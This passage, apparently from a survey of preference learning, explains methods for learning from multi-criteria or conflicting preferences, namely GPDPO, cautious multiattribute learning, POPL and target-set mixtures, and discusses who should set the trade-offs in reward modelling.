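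For each setting, the table compares GPDPO's accuracy on the 597 test questions with that of the best of three earlier methods. The third reward is for correct formatting.

| Model | Rewards | Best earlier method | GPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2 | 62.48 | 64.99 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 65.49 | 66.00 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 | 62.48 | 63.32 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3 | 64.15 | 65.33 |

GPDPO leads in all four settings, but by only 3 to 15 questions. Each figure comes from a single training run and has a sampling error of about two points. GPDPO also still makes some trade-offs, because it trains on an equally weighted sum of normalised rewards for the responses that pass the filter, and that sum can rank two incomparable responses.

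### Ranking only what the data settle

Some incomparable pairs can still be ranked. In the earlier exercise with points P, Q, R and S, any ratio of the two weights between 1.4 and 3.5 fitted the ratings, and Vojtáš's method used one of them. A more cautious method would rank two options only if every ratio in that range gave the same order. An option that leads by 0.3 on the first attribute and trails by 0.3 on the second wins at every ratio above 1, so it would be ranked higher. An option that leads by 0.1 and trails by 0.2 wins only at ratios above 2, so that pair would stay unranked.

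*Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for attributes that an option either has or lacks. Suppose a person prefers attribute 4 to 3, 3 to 2, and 2 to 1, and the value of an option is the sum of its attributes' values. An option with attributes 2 and 4 must then beat one with 1 and 3, although neither dominates the other. But these preferences don't determine whether attributes 1 and 4 together beat 2 and 3. If the four attributes have values 1, 2, 3 and 5, the totals are 6 and 5, but if the values are 1, 3, 4 and 5, the totals are 6 and 7. Both sets of values fit the known preferences, so the method makes no prediction.

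To check a pair, the method uses linear programming to find the values that fit the data and most favour option B over option A. It predicts A over B only if A still scores higher under those values. If no sum of separate attribute values fits the data, the method adds values for as few and as small combinations of attributes as possible. As long as the same set of combinations still fits, further comparisons can add predictions but not remove them. When a comparison requires a new combination, some earlier predictions may disappear.

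In simulations with five attributes, the method made fewer predictions than a single best-fitting utility function or a support vector machine (a standard classifier), but a larger share of its predictions were correct. The simulated people made no mistakes, however. If a real rater answered carelessly, the method could end up adding an interaction between attributes that isn't part of the rater's preferences. If a rater preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function would be compatible with the answers.

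### Keeping several reward functions

Raters who disagree can cause the same problem, because a single utility function may not fit all their comparisons. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with POPL, a method that keeps a set of reward functions or policies and doesn't require raters' group labels. POPL treats each comparison as an objective that a candidate reward function or policy either meets or fails, so "Pareto-optimal" here refers to agreement with raters' choices rather than to attribute scores.

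POPL starts with a pool of random candidates. To select one, it shuffles the comparisons and goes through them in order, each time keeping only the candidates that agree with the rater. If none agree, it keeps all the remaining ones. It stops when one candidate remains or the comparisons run out. Each new shuffle gives priority to different comparisons, so repeated selections favour different groups. POPL then randomly changes the selected candidates and repeats the process.

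In the false reversal of A and B, one rater preferred B to C and the other preferred C to A. POPL could select a candidate with either rater's weights, depending on which comparison comes first, and both candidates rank A above B. But if the pool also contained a candidate that ranks B first, C second and A last, POPL would select it every time because it agrees with both comparisons. A Pareto constraint on the candidates would exclude it, so the constraint is useful even to a developer who wants to keep conflicting views apart.

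Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, without noise, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal on the pooled comparisons. Noise weakens this result, because a poor candidate can survive if it is the only one that agrees with a mistaken comparison.

POPL was tested on a language-model reward, using human comparisons. Each comparison was made for either helpfulness or harmlessness, but the data did not show which. The jailbreak rate measures failures on prompts where the two goals conflict.

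| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| POPL, mean of the set | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, 10th percentile of the set | 15.0% | 65.7% |
| Categorical DPL, cautious version | 13.4% | 66.2% |

POPL reduced jailbreaks but also slightly reduced helpfulness. The rival method in the last row, which predicts a range of rewards for each answer, did better than the 10th-percentile version of POPL on both measures. To score an answer, the researchers had to reduce POPL's set of rewards to one number. The mean and the 10th percentile are both monotone if every reward in the set is, but they lead to different trade-offs, and the researchers had to choose between them.

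### Setting a target for each criterion

*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that makes this choice explicit. People compare options separately on each criterion, and the designer specifies which combinations of win rates are acceptable, called the target set. For example, a driving policy might have to win at least 40 percent of comparisons on comfort and at least 40 percent on speed. If one combination is acceptable, any combination at least as high on every criterion must be acceptable too, which is a form of the Pareto order.

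The method then looks for a mixture of options whose win rates against the mixture's toughest opponent come as close as possible to the target. Mixtures matter because people may like a compromise better than either extreme. In the paper's illustration, 60 percent of people prefer a comfortable policy to a fast one, yet a majority prefers an equal mixture of the two to either one. Finding the best mixture is a convex optimization problem if the target set is convex. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of options, but only in proportion to the number of criteria.

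Bhatia and colleagues tested two target sets, fixed in advance, on simulated driving. Fifty people compared five policies on five criteria, such as predictability and collision risk. Policy C won the overall comparisons and also won under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried. Another 41 people then compared C with the mixture that each target set had produced. Sixty-six percent preferred one mixture, which was mostly policy E with some of C, to C alone, but 71 percent preferred C to the other mixture.

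The researchers report a p-value of 0.03 for the successful mixture. They had two chances to beat C, and allowing for that roughly doubles the p-value to 0.06. The two mixtures also gave opposite results, which shows how much the outcome depends on the target set.

### Who makes the trade-off

A deployed system still has to choose, because a chatbot usually sends one answer and a developer releases one model. A critic can therefore object that leaving options unranked only postpones the trade-off. For example, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the view that goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness have no natural single scale, but its method maximises one goal while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds, which someone has to set.

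Setting a threshold also makes a trade-off between attributes. If a developer requires a correctness of at least 3 and picks the most helpful answer that qualifies, A beats C. If the threshold is 2, C beats A. The threshold of 3 also leaves A and B tied, since both have a helpfulness of 3, so the developer needs a tie-break to reward A's extra correctness.

Defenders of postponement can reply that someone then makes the trade-off openly and can be held responsible for it. A company can publish a rule that no answer may score below 3 for correctness, and others can challenge it. In a fitted reward, the same trade-off may depend on which raters the company hired and which votes it deleted, without anyone deciding on it. Bhatia and colleagues accept that the designer has to choose the target set in their method, and warn that a bad choice could cause unexpected behaviour.

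The reply is persuasive only if someone makes the decision. A developer who averages several rewards because that is the default has thought no more about the trade-off than one who fits a single reward. Raters' overall verdicts are evidence of what people want, and a threshold that one developer chooses could give raters less say. It would be better to estimate the trade-off from those verdicts, then have a named person approve or change the estimate.

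Postponing the choice can also leave a person with a long list of undominated options, because few pairs are comparable when there are many independent attributes. And if a system treats "unranked" as permission to switch, it may move from answer A to C and then to B, even though A dominates B, because C is incomparable to both. It can avoid this by keeping a record of the options it has considered and rejecting any new option that one of them dominates.
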